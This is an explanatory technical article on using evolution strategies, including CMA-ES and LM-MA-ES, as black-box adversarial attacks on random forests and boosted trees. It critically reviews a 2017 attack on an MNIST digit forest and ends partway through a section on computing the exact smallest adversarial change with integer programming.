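# Evolution strategies as black-box attacks on non-smooth classifiers

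## Why gradients fail on step-like classifiers, and how a search can do without them

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a file to "malicious" or "harmless". An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier that got the original right gets it wrong. Most methods for finding adversarial examples grew out of work on neural networks and follow the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output rises or falls as each number in the input changes. Decision trees and ensembles of them have no usable gradient, because their output stays flat and then jumps. Evolution strategies search without a gradient. They sample candidates around a current point, rank them by score and move toward the best. Because they need only the model's outputs, an attacker can use them without seeing inside the model, which is called a black-box attack, and a tester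 can use them on models that gradient methods cannot handle.

### The size of a change, and what an attack proves

To say that an input has changed only "slightly", we need a way to measure the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts a changed input as adversarial when the model gets it wrong and its distance from the original is within a small limit, ε. This distance is commonly measured with the l-infinity or l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, where a feature is one of the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the features. For example, if an attacker brightens all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has size 0.1 in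 l-infinity and 2.8 in l2. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both norms, so it is the larger of the two changes in l-infinity but the smaller in l2.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the model is wrong when the margin is below zero. In a random forest, the score of a class is the share of trees that vote for it. The minimum adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of a set of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a fixed size.

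Attacks can lower an estimate of robustness but never confirm it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. One adversarial example shows that a classifier is not robust for that input and that size of change, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is robust, since a better attack, or the same one with more queries, may succeed. The distance that an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance, and the robust accuracy that a tester measures with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Establishing a lower bound on either requires a proof. Random trials are especially weak evidence of robustness. For a system that fails one time in a billion, Carlini and colleagues put the chance of hitting a failure in a million trials at just under 0.1%.

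In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) tested neural networks with an attack that does not use gradient descent. The robust accuracies they measured were similar to or significantly lower than those from standard gradient attacks, so the standard attacks had overestimated the robustness of some networks.

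### What the attacker can learn

A white-box attacker can read the whole model, including every threshold and leaf in a tree ensemble. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends inputs and receives class scores or probabilities. In a hard-label attack, the attacker receives only the predicted class. Each request for the model's output on one input is a query, and queries cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial image filter that charged about $2.40 per thousand predictions, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

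An attack needs more queries when the classifier returns less information. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a neural network that classifies photographs, and each attack had to make it output a particular wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the network returned scores and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label.

### Boxes with constant outputs

White-box access to a neural network gives an attacker the gradient, while access to a tree gives the thresholds but no gradient. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes how a tree computes its output, which explains why there is no gradient. An input enters at the root. Each internal node compares one feature with one threshold and sends the input left if the feature is at or below the threshold, and right otherwise. The leaf at the end of the path holds a fixed number,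 which is the tree's output.

Each comparison on the path to a leaf of a decision tree restricts one feature to one side of a threshold. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore fill an axis-aligned box, which may be unbounded in some directions. A tree with N leaves divides the input space into N such boxes, and its output is constant within each.

An ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, which are votes in a random forest and scores in boosted trees. With K trees, the sum is constant wherever inputs reach the same K leaves, one per tree. Each leaf covers a box, and the overlap of K boxes is also a box. The sum is therefore still a step function, though adding trees makes the boxes smaller and more numerous, and usually makes the jumps between neighbouring boxes smaller.

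A step-like classifier gives the same output everywhere inside a box, so the gradient there is zero. On a wall between boxes, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. Papers differ in which of these facts they stress. Loshchilov, Glasmachers and Beyer (2017), in *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization*, write that the gradient of a random forest is zero and therefore uninformative, and they place simple nearest-neighbour classifiers in the same group. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) states that the gradient does not exist for forests and boosted trees. In both cases, the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. A randomly chosen input almost never lies exactly on a wall, so the attacker will almost always find a gradient of zero.

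The fast gradient sign method, the simplest gradient attack, moves every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*). When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack returns the original input, and repeating the step changes nothing. A tester who mistook this for robustness would report that the ensemble loses no accuracy under attack. Neural networks can also appear robust when their gradients exist but are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking.

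### Three trees on one feature

A toy forest of three trees illustrates the problem. Each tree splits the same single feature once, at thresholds of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60. A tree votes for class A when the feature is at or below its threshold and for class B otherwise. The input is 0.50, and its correct class is A.

| Feature value | Votes for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| above 0.52, up to 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
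| above 0.55, up to 0.60 | 1 of 3 | −1/3 |
| above 0.60 | 0 of 3 | −1 |

The forest misclassifies the input once the feature exceeds 0.55, so the minimum adversarial distance is 0.05. The input counts as robust if an attacker may change the feature by up to 0.04, but not if the limit is 0.06.

An attacker who cannot read the thresholds might try to measure the slope of the margin. The standard way is to query the model slightly above and slightly below the input, then divide the difference in margin by the distance between the two points. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a step of 0.0001 on each side in all its experiments on neural networks. Here, the two queries would be 0.5001 and 0.4999, which both have margin 1, so the measured slope is zero.

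Now suppose the attacker samples more widely and queries 0.49, 0.53 and 0.57. The margins are 1, 1/3 and −1/3. Ranking them from lowest to highest shows that the feature should increase, and the best candidate, 0.57, is already an adversarial example. Its distance from the input is 0.07, an upper bound on the true minimum of 0.05. If the candidates had been 0.49, 0.505 and 0.515, all three margins would have been 1 and the attack would have failed, even though the forest was no more robust.

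### Turning steps into a slope

An evolution strategy averages the margin over many random points around the input and estimates how that average would change if all the points shifted together. The average has a slope even where the margin is flat, because the shift moves some points across a step in the margin.

Let f be the margin, x the input, z a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; one draw per feature if there are several) and s the sampling spread. Write E for the average over z. Then

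gradient of E[f(x + sz)] = E[f(x + sz) z] / s

The right-hand side contains values of f but no derivatives of f. Ilyas and colleagues, following earlier work by Daan Wierstra and colleagues, obtain the identity by differentiating the sampling distribution instead of the model. The average is an integral over all points u of the margin f(u) weighted by p(u), a bell curve centred on x. Moving x shifts the curve but leaves the steps of f where they are, so only p needs differentiating and f need not be smooth. The derivative of p(u) with respect to x is p(u)(u − x)/s². Since u − x equals sz, the extra factor is z/s, which gives the formula.

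Two queries are enough for a crude estimate of the slope. With s = 0.05, the opposite draws z = 0.6 and z = −0.6 land on 0.53 and 0.47, where the margins are 1/3 and 1. Multiplying each margin by its z gives 0.2 and −0.6. Their average is −0.2, and dividing by s gives a slope of −4. The draws z = 0.2 and z = −0.2 land on 0.51 and 0.49, where both margins are 1, so the products cancel and the estimate is zero. A pair gives a nonzero estimate only if at least one of its samples crosses a wall.

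In the toy forest, the margin drops by 2/3 at each threshold, so the exact smoothed slope is −2/3 times the sum of the bell curve's heights at the thresholds. At s = 0.05, the heights at 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 are about 7.4, 4.8 and 1.1, which gives a slope of about −8.9, but other spreads give very different slopes.

| Spread s | Samples beyond the first threshold | Smoothed slope at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
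| 0.001 | practically none | practically 0 |
| 0.005 | about 3 in 100,000 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | −3.6 |
| 0.05 | 34% | −8.9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | −1.6 |

The standard deviation of the samples has to match the distance between steps. At 0.001, the nearest threshold is twenty standard deviations away, so no realistic number of queries would produce a sample beyond it. At 0.5, nearly half the samples cross all three thresholds, and the slope weakens because the steps are small compared with the spread of the samples. A spread this wide also wastes queries on points far outside any reasonable limit on the change.

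That holds for any gradient-free method, not only averaging. The two-sided difference fails with a step of 0.0001, but with a step of 0.03 it compares the outputs at 0.53 and 0.47 and gives a slope of about −11. A ranking also fails if every candidate lands in the same box.

The usual settings are too small for trees. Ilyas and colleagues used a spread of 0.001, and Roith and colleagues kept that value in 2026 for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, where it is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks, sets the difference step of its ZOO attack to 0.0001 by default. These values are sensible for a smooth network. Chen and colleagues note that the error of their difference formula shrinks with the square of the step, and Roith and colleagues prove that for smooth functions the averaged estimate approaches the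 true gradient as the spread shrinks. On a tree ensemble the true gradient is zero, so a more accurate estimate is closer to zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The problem is less severe for a large ensemble, which has thousands of thresholds, some of them close to any given input. But the nearby thresholds may belong to features that hardly matter, and the attacker cannot know this in advance.

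Hard-label attacks face the same difficulty on every model, because even a smooth neural network looks like a step function when the attacker sees only its label. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) writes the attacker's loss as a function with two values, 1 while the attack has failed and −1 once it has succeeded. In the toy forest, 0.49 and 0.53 both return "A", so the attacker can no longer detect the step at 0.52, only the wall at 0.55. One remedy is again to average. Ilyas and colleagues query labels at 50 random points around each candidate and use the average result as a substitute score. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* instead searches over directions, measuring the distance in each direction at which the label changes. That distance usually varies continuously with the direction, so a gradient estimator can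 work on it.

### A plain evolution strategy

Evolution strategies go back to the 1960s and 1970s and took their inspiration from biological mutation. For an attack with class scores, a plain version starts at the original input and repeats five steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw a handful of candidates from a bell curve around the current point, with spread s.
2. **Evaluate.** Query the model on each candidate and compute its margin.
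3. **Rank.** Sort the candidates from the lowest margin to the highest.
4. **Recombine.** Move the current point to a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best.
5. **Adapt the step size.** Increase s if recent moves kept going the same way, and reduce it if they cancelled one another out.

In the version Loshchilov and colleagues describe, the number of candidates grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. An image with 784 pixels, for example, needs 23 queries per round. More elaborate strategies also learn in which directions to stretch the cloud of samples.

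On the toy forest, one round is enough to reach class B. The candidates 0.49, 0.53 and 0.57 have margins 1, 1/3 and −1/3. The search keeps the two with the lowest margins, 0.57 and 0.53, and averages them with weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, which come from Loshchilov and colleagues' formula. The average, 0.562, becomes the new current point, and the forest classifies it as B. It is 0.062 from the original, while the best candidate was 0.07 away.

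This calculation used only the order of the margins. The strategy would make the same move if the margins were 100, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 1/3 and −1/3, whereas the slope estimate from the previous section would change completely. This is an advantage for a step-like classifier, because the height of a jump may reflect how many trees happen to share a threshold. However, tied margins provide no information. With a spread of 0.001, every candidate has margin 1, so the ranking is arbitrary and the current point moves at random.

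Adapting the step size does not reliably correct an initial spread that is too small. The rule in Loshchilov and colleagues' algorithm compares the accumulated recent moves with those of a random walk. When all candidates tie, the moves are a random walk, so the rule has no systematic tendency to widen the search. The initial spread therefore matters for an evolution strategy as well, even though the algorithm adjusts it automatically afterward.

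Roith and colleagues saw this problem when they ran an evolution strategy against a neural network that classified small colour photographs. They tested two ways of limiting how much the attack could change an image. The first let candidates exceed the limit and pulled them back just before each query, which created flat regions where different candidates had equal loss. The second avoided these regions by building the limit into the search coordinates. With the first method, 0.5% of attacks failed and the successful ones took 984 queries on average. With the second, none failed and the average was 840. The difference was small, but the network was otherwise smooth.

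### Three families of gradient-free search

Papers use the term "gradient-free" differently. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) uses it only for heuristic searches that use no gradients at all. Carlini and colleagues also apply it to attacks that estimate a gradient from the model's outputs. This broader definition, which is more useful for trees, covers any attack that never uses the model's true gradient. It includes three families of attacks.

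**Coordinate-wise differences** vary one feature at a time. Chen and colleagues' ZOO is the standard example. The method needs two queries per feature, so a full gradient for a 299 by 299 colour image, which has 268,203 features, would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by updating small batches of pixels. Trees add another difficulty, because reaching a particular leaf may require changing several features together. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with white-box searches on boosted trees for handwritten digits. A search that moved one feature at a time stopped at changes with an average l2 size of 0.229, while one that could jump to any other leaf of a tree got down to 0.081. These searches read the trees' thresholds directly, which a black-box attack cannot do, but a black-box attack that moves one feature at a time faces the same obstacle.

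**Estimating gradients from random directions** means changing all features at once and applying the averaging formula. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate, in opposite pairs, and reported that this took two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. They call the method natural evolution strategies (NES). The name is misleading because their version keeps the spread fixed and uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so it lacks steps 3 and 5 of the plain evolution strategy.

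**Searches that only compare candidates** never compute a slope. They include the plain evolution strategy, genetic algorithms, and random searches such as Square Attack, which tries a random change and keeps it if the score improves.

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) describes evolution strategies in general as essentially gradient-based, because they descend along a finite-difference approximation of the gradient. That description fits NES but not the simplest method in the paper's comparison, the (1+1) evolution strategy, which mutates one candidate and keeps whichever of the two versions scores better. One reason for the confusion is that the way some strategies update their sampling distribution can be interpreted as a gradient step, as Loshchilov and colleagues point out. But that gradient is taken with respect to the distribution's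 parameters, and it can be informative where the classifier's own gradient is zero.

Whether an attack estimates gradients does not determine how many queries it needs. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, direct applications of standard heuristic optimisers used queries less efficiently than gradient-estimating attacks, but several newer gradient-free searches significantly outperformed the gradient-estimating attacks. The attacks compared mostly targeted neural networks, whose scores respond to small changes in the input. On a forest, both kinds of attack must first move a sample across a split threshold before the score can change.

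## The 2017 attack on a random forest that reads handwritten digits

In 2017, Loshchilov and colleagues used evolution strategies to fool a random forest that recognised handwritten digits. The attack was the last experiment in a paper about optimisation. The paper introduced LM-MA-ES, a strategy for problems with hundreds or thousands of variables, and the attack tested whether it was useful in machine learning. LM-MA-ES simplifies MA-ES, which simplifies CMA-ES, a widely used modern evolution strategy. Like the plain strategy, all three sample, rank and recombine candidates and adapt the step size, but they also learn the shape of the distribution from which they draw candidates.

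### CMA-ES: a learned covariance matrix

The plain evolution strategy adds independent noise of the same strength to every feature. Most of that noise is wasted if only certain combinations of changes help, as happens when several features must cross their thresholds together to reach a new leaf.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, stretches the cloud toward combinations that have worked. The covariance matrix C is a square table with one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal holds the variance of the noise on each feature, and the other entries describe how strongly the noise on two features rises and falls together. Each candidate is

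x = y + s d, with d drawn from N(0, C)

where y is the current point, s is the step size and N(0, C) is a bell curve with mean zero and covariance C. The search starts with the identity matrix, which gives a round cloud. After each round, the strategy moves y to a weighted average, as the plain strategy does, and updates the matrix:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢ dᵢ dᵢᵀ

Here dᵢ is the step that produced the i-th best candidate, wᵢ is its weight, and p is the evolution path, a sum of recent moves in which older moves count less. The learning rates c₁ and c₂ set how much of the old matrix is replaced by new information. The product d dᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th component of d times the k-th.

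Suppose there are only two pixels and the cloud is round, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best step brightened both pixels by 1, and the strategy learns from that step alone at a rate of 0.2. The new matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. The variance rises to 1.2 in the direction where both pixels brighten or darken together and falls to 0.8 in the direction where one brightens as the other darkens. The next candidates are therefore more likely to change both pixels in the same way.

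A step that darkened both pixels by 1 would have produced the same matrix, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* that the evolution path restores this lost information about the step's sign. If the search brightens both pixels in one round and darkens them in the next, the moves cancel in the path, which then adds almost nothing to the matrix. If it brightens them round after round, the path grows long and the cloud stretches quickly in that direction.

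The length of the path also controls the step size. In a simplified form, which Loshchilov and colleagues use, the rule is

s ← s · exp[(c/2)(|p|²/n − 1)]

where n is the number of features and c is another learning rate. A random walk gives a squared length of about n, which leaves the step size roughly constant. The step size grows when the path is longer than that and shrinks when it is shorter. CMA-ES keeps separate paths for the matrix and the step size.

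Learning the covariance matrix is slow. For 784 features it has 307,720 distinct entries, and Hansen recommends learning rates of the order of 1/n², where n is the number of features, because higher rates can make the matrix degenerate. The step size is a single number and adapts much sooner.

### MA-ES and LM-MA-ES: the same idea with less to store

To draw a sample from N(0, C), CMA-ES takes a vector z of independent standard normal draws and multiplies it by the square root of C. Computing that square root is expensive and can be numerically unstable. MA-ES, the matrix adaptation evolution strategy, drops the covariance matrix and keeps a transformation matrix M that plays the part of the square root, so that d = Mz. Its update is

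M ← M [I + (c₁/2)(p pᵀ − I) + (c₂/2)(Σ wᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ − I)]

where I is the identity matrix. The learning rates are halved because the square root of 1 + e is about 1 + e/2 when e is small. One evolution path now serves both the matrix and the step size. According to Loshchilov and colleagues, this simplification costs nothing in performance. But M still has n² entries, and each sample takes about n² operations.

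LM-MA-ES, where LM stands for "limited memory", never builds the matrix. Its derivation leaves out the c₂ term. What remains of one update, applied to a vector z, is

(1 − c₁/2) z + (c₁/2) p (p · z)

The product p · z is a single number, so this calculation needs only the vector p. After t rounds, M is a chain of t such updates, and the strategy could compute Mz from t stored paths. To stop the list from growing, LM-MA-ES keeps a fixed number of vectors, 4 + 3 ln n with the logarithmic term rounded down, which is 23 for 784 features. It builds each step by starting with d = z and applying

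d ← (1 − aⱼ) d + aⱼ vⱼ (vⱼ · d)

for each stored vector vⱼ in turn. Every vⱼ is itself an evolution path, a fading sum of the same successful steps, but each has a different memory. The learning rate for updating vⱼ is 23/(4ʲ⁻¹ n), so each vector forgets four times more slowly than the one before it. Its influence on the samples, aⱼ, is 1/(1.5ʲ⁻¹ n).

For 784 features, the 23 vectors hold 18,032 numbers, compared with 614,656 in the full matrix. Memory and time per sample grow with n log n instead of n². On six standard test functions with up to 1,024 variables, LM-MA-ES always ran faster than MA-ES, sometimes by a factor of 100, and often needed fewer function evaluations. Those functions are continuous, however, so the results are weak evidence of how the strategy behaves on a surface made of steps.

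### The forest and the two-part objective

Loshchilov and colleagues trained a forest of 1,000 trees on 60,000 images from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 grey-scale images of the digits 0 to 9, and tested it on another 10,000. Each image is a list of 784 pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The forest classified 9,721 of the test images correctly, an accuracy of 97.21%, which the paper mislabels as "test error". The team attacked each of these images once with MA-ES and once with LM-MA-ES.

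Every run started at the original image with a step size of 1, or one grey level. Hansen suggests about 0.3 times the width of the search range when the optimum could be anywhere in it, which would be 76 grey levels here. The much smaller value suits a search for a nearby point. Each run was limited to 1,000 queries, or about 44 rounds of 23 candidates.

The strategies minimised an objective F with two parts. Let x₀ be the original image:

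- F(x) = the margin of x, while the forest still gives the correct class
- F(x) = −1 / |x − x₀|, once it gives any other class

The vertical bars denote the l2 distance. While the label is correct, F falls as trees switch their votes from the correct digit to its strongest rival. With 1,000 trees, one such switch lowers the margin by 0.002, so the steps are much finer than in the toy forest with three trees. Once the label flips, F becomes negative, and it falls further as the image moves back toward the original. So any misclassified image ranks ahead of any correctly classified one, and misclassified images rank higher the closer they are to the original.

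On the toy forest, the earlier round moved the current point from 0.50 to 0.562, just past the decisive threshold at 0.55. Suppose the next candidates are 0.54, 0.556 and 0.57. The forest still assigns 0.54 to the correct class, so its value is the margin, 1/3. The other two have values of −17.9 and −14.3. The candidate at 0.556 therefore ranks first, 0.57 second and 0.54 last, so the search moves toward the threshold from above.

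The exact form of the formula −1/|x − x₀| has no effect, because the strategy uses only the order of the values. Any formula that increases with distance and stays below zero would produce the same moves. For these images, the distance minus 10,000 would work equally well.

### What the two strategies found

| | LM-MA-ES | MA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Images fooled, out of 9,721 | 6,321 (65.0%) | 6,152 (63.3%) |
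| Time for all runs on a laptop | about 2 hours | about 7 hours |
| Runs with the lower final objective | 7,171 | 2,550 |

Both strategies fooled the forest on nearly two thirds of the images. LM-MA-ES took about 0.7 seconds per image and MA-ES about 2.6. Both had the same number of queries, so the difference in running time comes from their internal arithmetic.

LM-MA-ES reached a lower objective on almost three quarters of the images but fooled the forest on only 169 more. So on most of the images where it did better, it must have either lowered the margin without flipping the label or brought an image that already fooled the forest closer to the original. The progress curves suggest the latter. Loshchilov and colleagues sorted the images by initial margin and plotted the median run for each group of 100. The two algorithms differed substantially only on the easiest images, where MA-ES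 failed to improve its solution. On such images the label probably flips early, leaving most of the budget for reducing the distance.

As a control, they ran a plain evolution strategy that adapts only its step size. They report that MA-ES was only insignificantly better, but they give no figures. The matrix that MA-ES learns therefore contributed almost nothing to its success, which came almost entirely from sampling, ranking and averaging.

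### Why learning fewer directions helped

Loshchilov and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the learning problem. They call adapting a full 784-by-784 matrix with 1,000 queries "a hopeless undertaking", but 23 directions are much easier to learn. With fewer directions, LM-MA-ES can use learning rates up to several orders of magnitude higher.

The published settings support the first half of this explanation. For 784 features and 23 candidates, the two terms in the MA-ES update replace about 0.0009% of the matrix per round, or 0.04% over 44 rounds. The cloud stays practically as round as it was at the start, so MA-ES should behave like the plain strategy, as it did in the control.

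The use of 23 directions is harder to justify. Most of the stored vectors start at zero and are designed to accumulate information over far more iterations than the run contains, so they have grown very little when the queries run out. The table gives estimates calculated from the published settings, assuming that the vectors grow as they would under random selection.

| Stored vector | Memory, in rounds | Extra spread along it after 44 rounds |
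|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | about 90% |
| 2 | 136 | about 30% |
| 3 | 545 | about 7% |
| 4 | 2,182 | about 1% |
| 5 to 23 | 8,700 or more | less than 0.5% in total |

Consistent progress in one direction would make the vectors longer and the effect larger. But the vectors all sum the same steps, so in such a short run they point in similar directions. LM-MA-ES probably learned little more than one useful direction per image, the direction it was already moving in. By a similar estimate, MA-ES stretched its cloud of samples along its path by at most about 2%. These estimates are still consistent with a weaker version of the low-rank explanation, in which LM-MA-ES did better because it learned one or two directions quickly.

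Stretching the cloud along the line the search has already travelled would also help after the label has flipped, because the original image lies back along that line. This would explain why LM-MA-ES gained more in the objective than in the number of images fooled, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Loshchilov and colleagues also cite an image from one successful LM-MA-ES attack. It shows the amplified difference between the original and the changed image, and it contains a bright blob, which they take as a sign that the strategy had found a meaningful subspace. They write that the plain strategy applies only white noise. A single image cannot establish a general difference between the methods, and the estimates above suggest that even LM-MA-ES candidates consist almost entirely of unstructured noise. A blob could still emerge in the current point, which accumulates the selected steps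 from 44 rounds.

### Was the vulnerability surprising?

Loshchilov and colleagues conclude that the experiment uncovered "a surprising vulnerability of random forests". It showed that this forest had adversarial examples for at least 6,321 of the test images it classified correctly, and that a search with 1,000 queries and no access to the trees could find them. The 3,400 images for which LM-MA-ES found no adversarial examples may have them too.

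Earlier work helps in judging whether this result is surprising. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) had described both random forests and boosted trees as "extremely susceptible" to small changes. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6, then looked for the smallest change that would fool each one on 100 test images. Their forest had 80 trees and an error rate of 0.20%. They computed exact minima for the tree ensembles, the linear models and a classifier made of many linear pieces. For a neural network and a support vector machine, they could only run attacks, which give upper bounds on the smallest change. The tree ensembles ranked as the least robust on all four measures of distance, behind even the linear models.

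Loshchilov and colleagues cited this work as one of the "rather weak attacks" on non-differentiable classifiers. That description does not fit the exact method, which finds the smallest change that fools the model. However, the method needs white-box access, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The 2017 experiment was still new in that it used only the forest's outputs, covered all ten digits, and attacked thousands of images in a few hours.

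The experiment also lacks the comparisons needed to judge how vulnerable the forest was. Loshchilov and colleagues tested one forest on one set of images. They did not attack a second classifier under the same conditions, so the 65% figure is not evidence that forests are easier to fool than other models. They also ran no attacks other than evolution strategies. An attack using the true gradient would have been pointless, but one that estimates a gradient from widely spaced samples would have been a fair comparison. They do not report the simplest baseline, which is how often the forest fails when given 1,000 copies of an image with random noise and no search, so it is unknown how much the search contributed.

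They set no limit on the size of the change and published no distances. The share of images that survived the attack, 3,400 out of 10,000, is therefore not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. They judged similarity by eye and reported that the changed images were visually indistinguishable from the originals in all cases. They showed one pair and did not explain how they checked the thousands of others.

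Their judgement is plausible, because the small step size kept the changes small. In the first round, a typical pixel changes by about one grey level out of 255, and the largest change among the 784 pixels is usually a little over three. Even if the current point wandered at random for 44 rounds at that step size, a typical pixel would end up only two or three grey levels from its original value.

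An adversarial example can look the same as the original and still be much farther from it than the closest adversarial example. One grey level of noise on each of 784 pixels adds up to an l2 distance of 28 grey levels, whereas Zhang and colleagues computed exact minimum distances that averaged only about 4.6 for a different, less accurate forest on the same ten digits. The 2017 attack's objective rewarded closeness, but the attack made too few queries to narrow such a gap much. According to Hansen, the step size on a simple distance function ideally shrinks by a factor of about 1.28 every n queries, where n is the number of dimensions. At that pace, 1,000 queries on 784 pixels would shrink both the step size and the distance by a factor of about 1.4. The adversarial examples from 2017 were therefore probably several times farther from the originals than necessary, and the forest was correspondingly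 less robust than the attack showed.

### Clipping, rounding and black backgrounds

An evolution strategy produces values such as −0.7 and 1.3, which no 8-bit image can contain. Loshchilov and colleagues do not mention clipping values to the range from 0 to 255 or rounding them to whole numbers, and their objective includes neither step. Some of their 6,321 successes may therefore not correspond exactly to any image file.

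Clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 255 should not change the forest's classification. Training places each threshold between two values that occur in the training images, so no threshold lies below 0 or above 255. A pixel at −0.7 therefore falls on the same side of every threshold as a pixel at 0, and clipping it brings the image closer to the original.

Rounding can move a pixel across one of the forest's thresholds. scikit-learn, the library used in the attack, puts each threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and rounding never moves a pixel across it. If they are 0 and 2, the threshold is 1. A pixel at 1.3 is above that threshold but rounds down to 1, which counts as at or below it. Because an attack stops close to the boundary between classes, a few such changes could restore the correct label. Rounding the finished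 images and querying the forest again would test this, but Loshchilov and colleagues do not report doing so.

Thresholds close to zero may also explain why noise of one grey level was enough, though this is an inference, since nobody has published this forest's thresholds. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so a tree can usefully split on whether a pixel near the edge of a digit contains any ink, and a threshold just above zero does this. Ordinary training does nothing to avoid such a threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that most tree-learning algorithms ignore the distances between data points when they choose a split. In the paper's example of ten points, standard training picks a split that classifies 80% of them correctly but runs so close to the points that small changes can push all of them to the wrong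 side. Another split gets only 70% right but keeps that accuracy under the same changes.

Measurements on a related model support this. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes a histogram of the thresholds in boosted trees that separate the digits 2 and 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the normally trained trees split arbitrarily close to both ends, and more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. However, these were shallow boosted trees for only two digits. In the deeper trees of a forest, few training images reach a node far from the root, so the gap between zero and the next value may be wide, with the halfway point well above zero. Fragile thresholds should be most common near the root, where they affect every image.

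If a black pixel has a threshold at 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of one grey level pushes it over the threshold 31% of the time. In an image with 600 such pixels, about 185 would appear to contain ink in each candidate. With a threshold at 1.5, the rate would be 7%. With the spread that Ilyas and colleagues used, about a quarter of a grey level, the two rates would be 2.5% and practically zero. On this account, the attack succeeded partly because its initial step size happened to match the spacing of the lowest thresholds.

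This explanation would also narrow the conclusion about random forests to those trained on images with perfectly black backgrounds. The weakness might not appear at the same scale in photographs or tables of measurements. Two simple experiments could test the explanation. One is to count how many of the forest's thresholds lie below three grey levels. The other is to repeat the attack while holding every black pixel at zero. The success rate should fall sharply if background noise is the cause and change little if it is not.

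## Boosted trees and forests: how near black-box attacks come to the smallest change

Loshchilov and colleagues fooled a random forest on 65% of the digits it had classified correctly. They didn't publish distances, so there are only rough estimates of how much larger their changes were than the smallest that would have worked. For a tree ensemble, a tester with white-box access can compute that smallest change exactly and measure how far a black-box attack exceeds it.

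The smallest change is easy to calculate for a single tree. The tester measures the distance from the input to the box of every leaf that gives a wrong class and takes the smallest. An ensemble is harder because each of its boxes is the overlap of one leaf from each tree. K trees with N leaves each have up to N^K combinations. Many are impossible because their leaves do not overlap, but an ensemble of several hundred trees still has far too many to list.

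### The smallest change as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables, some of them restricted to whole numbers, subject to linear equations and inequalities. A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the answer. It then solves the problem with one variable fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and keeps branching in this way. It discards any branch whose lower bound is worse than the best solution found so far.

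The program has a split variable p for each condition of the form "this feature is at or below this threshold", with the value 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. It also has a leaf variable for each leaf of each tree, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Constraints tie the variables together:

- **Order of thresholds.** A feature that is at or below 0.52 is also at or below 0.55, so the first split variable cannot exceed the second.
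- **Paths through a tree.** The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. At the root, those on the left side add up to p. At a lower node, which the input may bypass, the rule weakens to: sum of left leaves ≤ p ≤ 1 − sum of right leaves.
- **Wrong class.** The outputs of the chosen leaves must add up to a score on the wrong side of zero.

In the toy forest from the first section, each tree has one split, so its two leaf variables are simply p and 1 − p. A vote for class A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1. With the input at 0.50 and thresholds at 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, the whole program is

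minimise 0.10 − 0.02 p₁ − 0.03 p₂ − 0.05 p₃

subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ and (2p₁ − 1) + (2p₂ − 1) + (2p₃ − 1) ≤ 0

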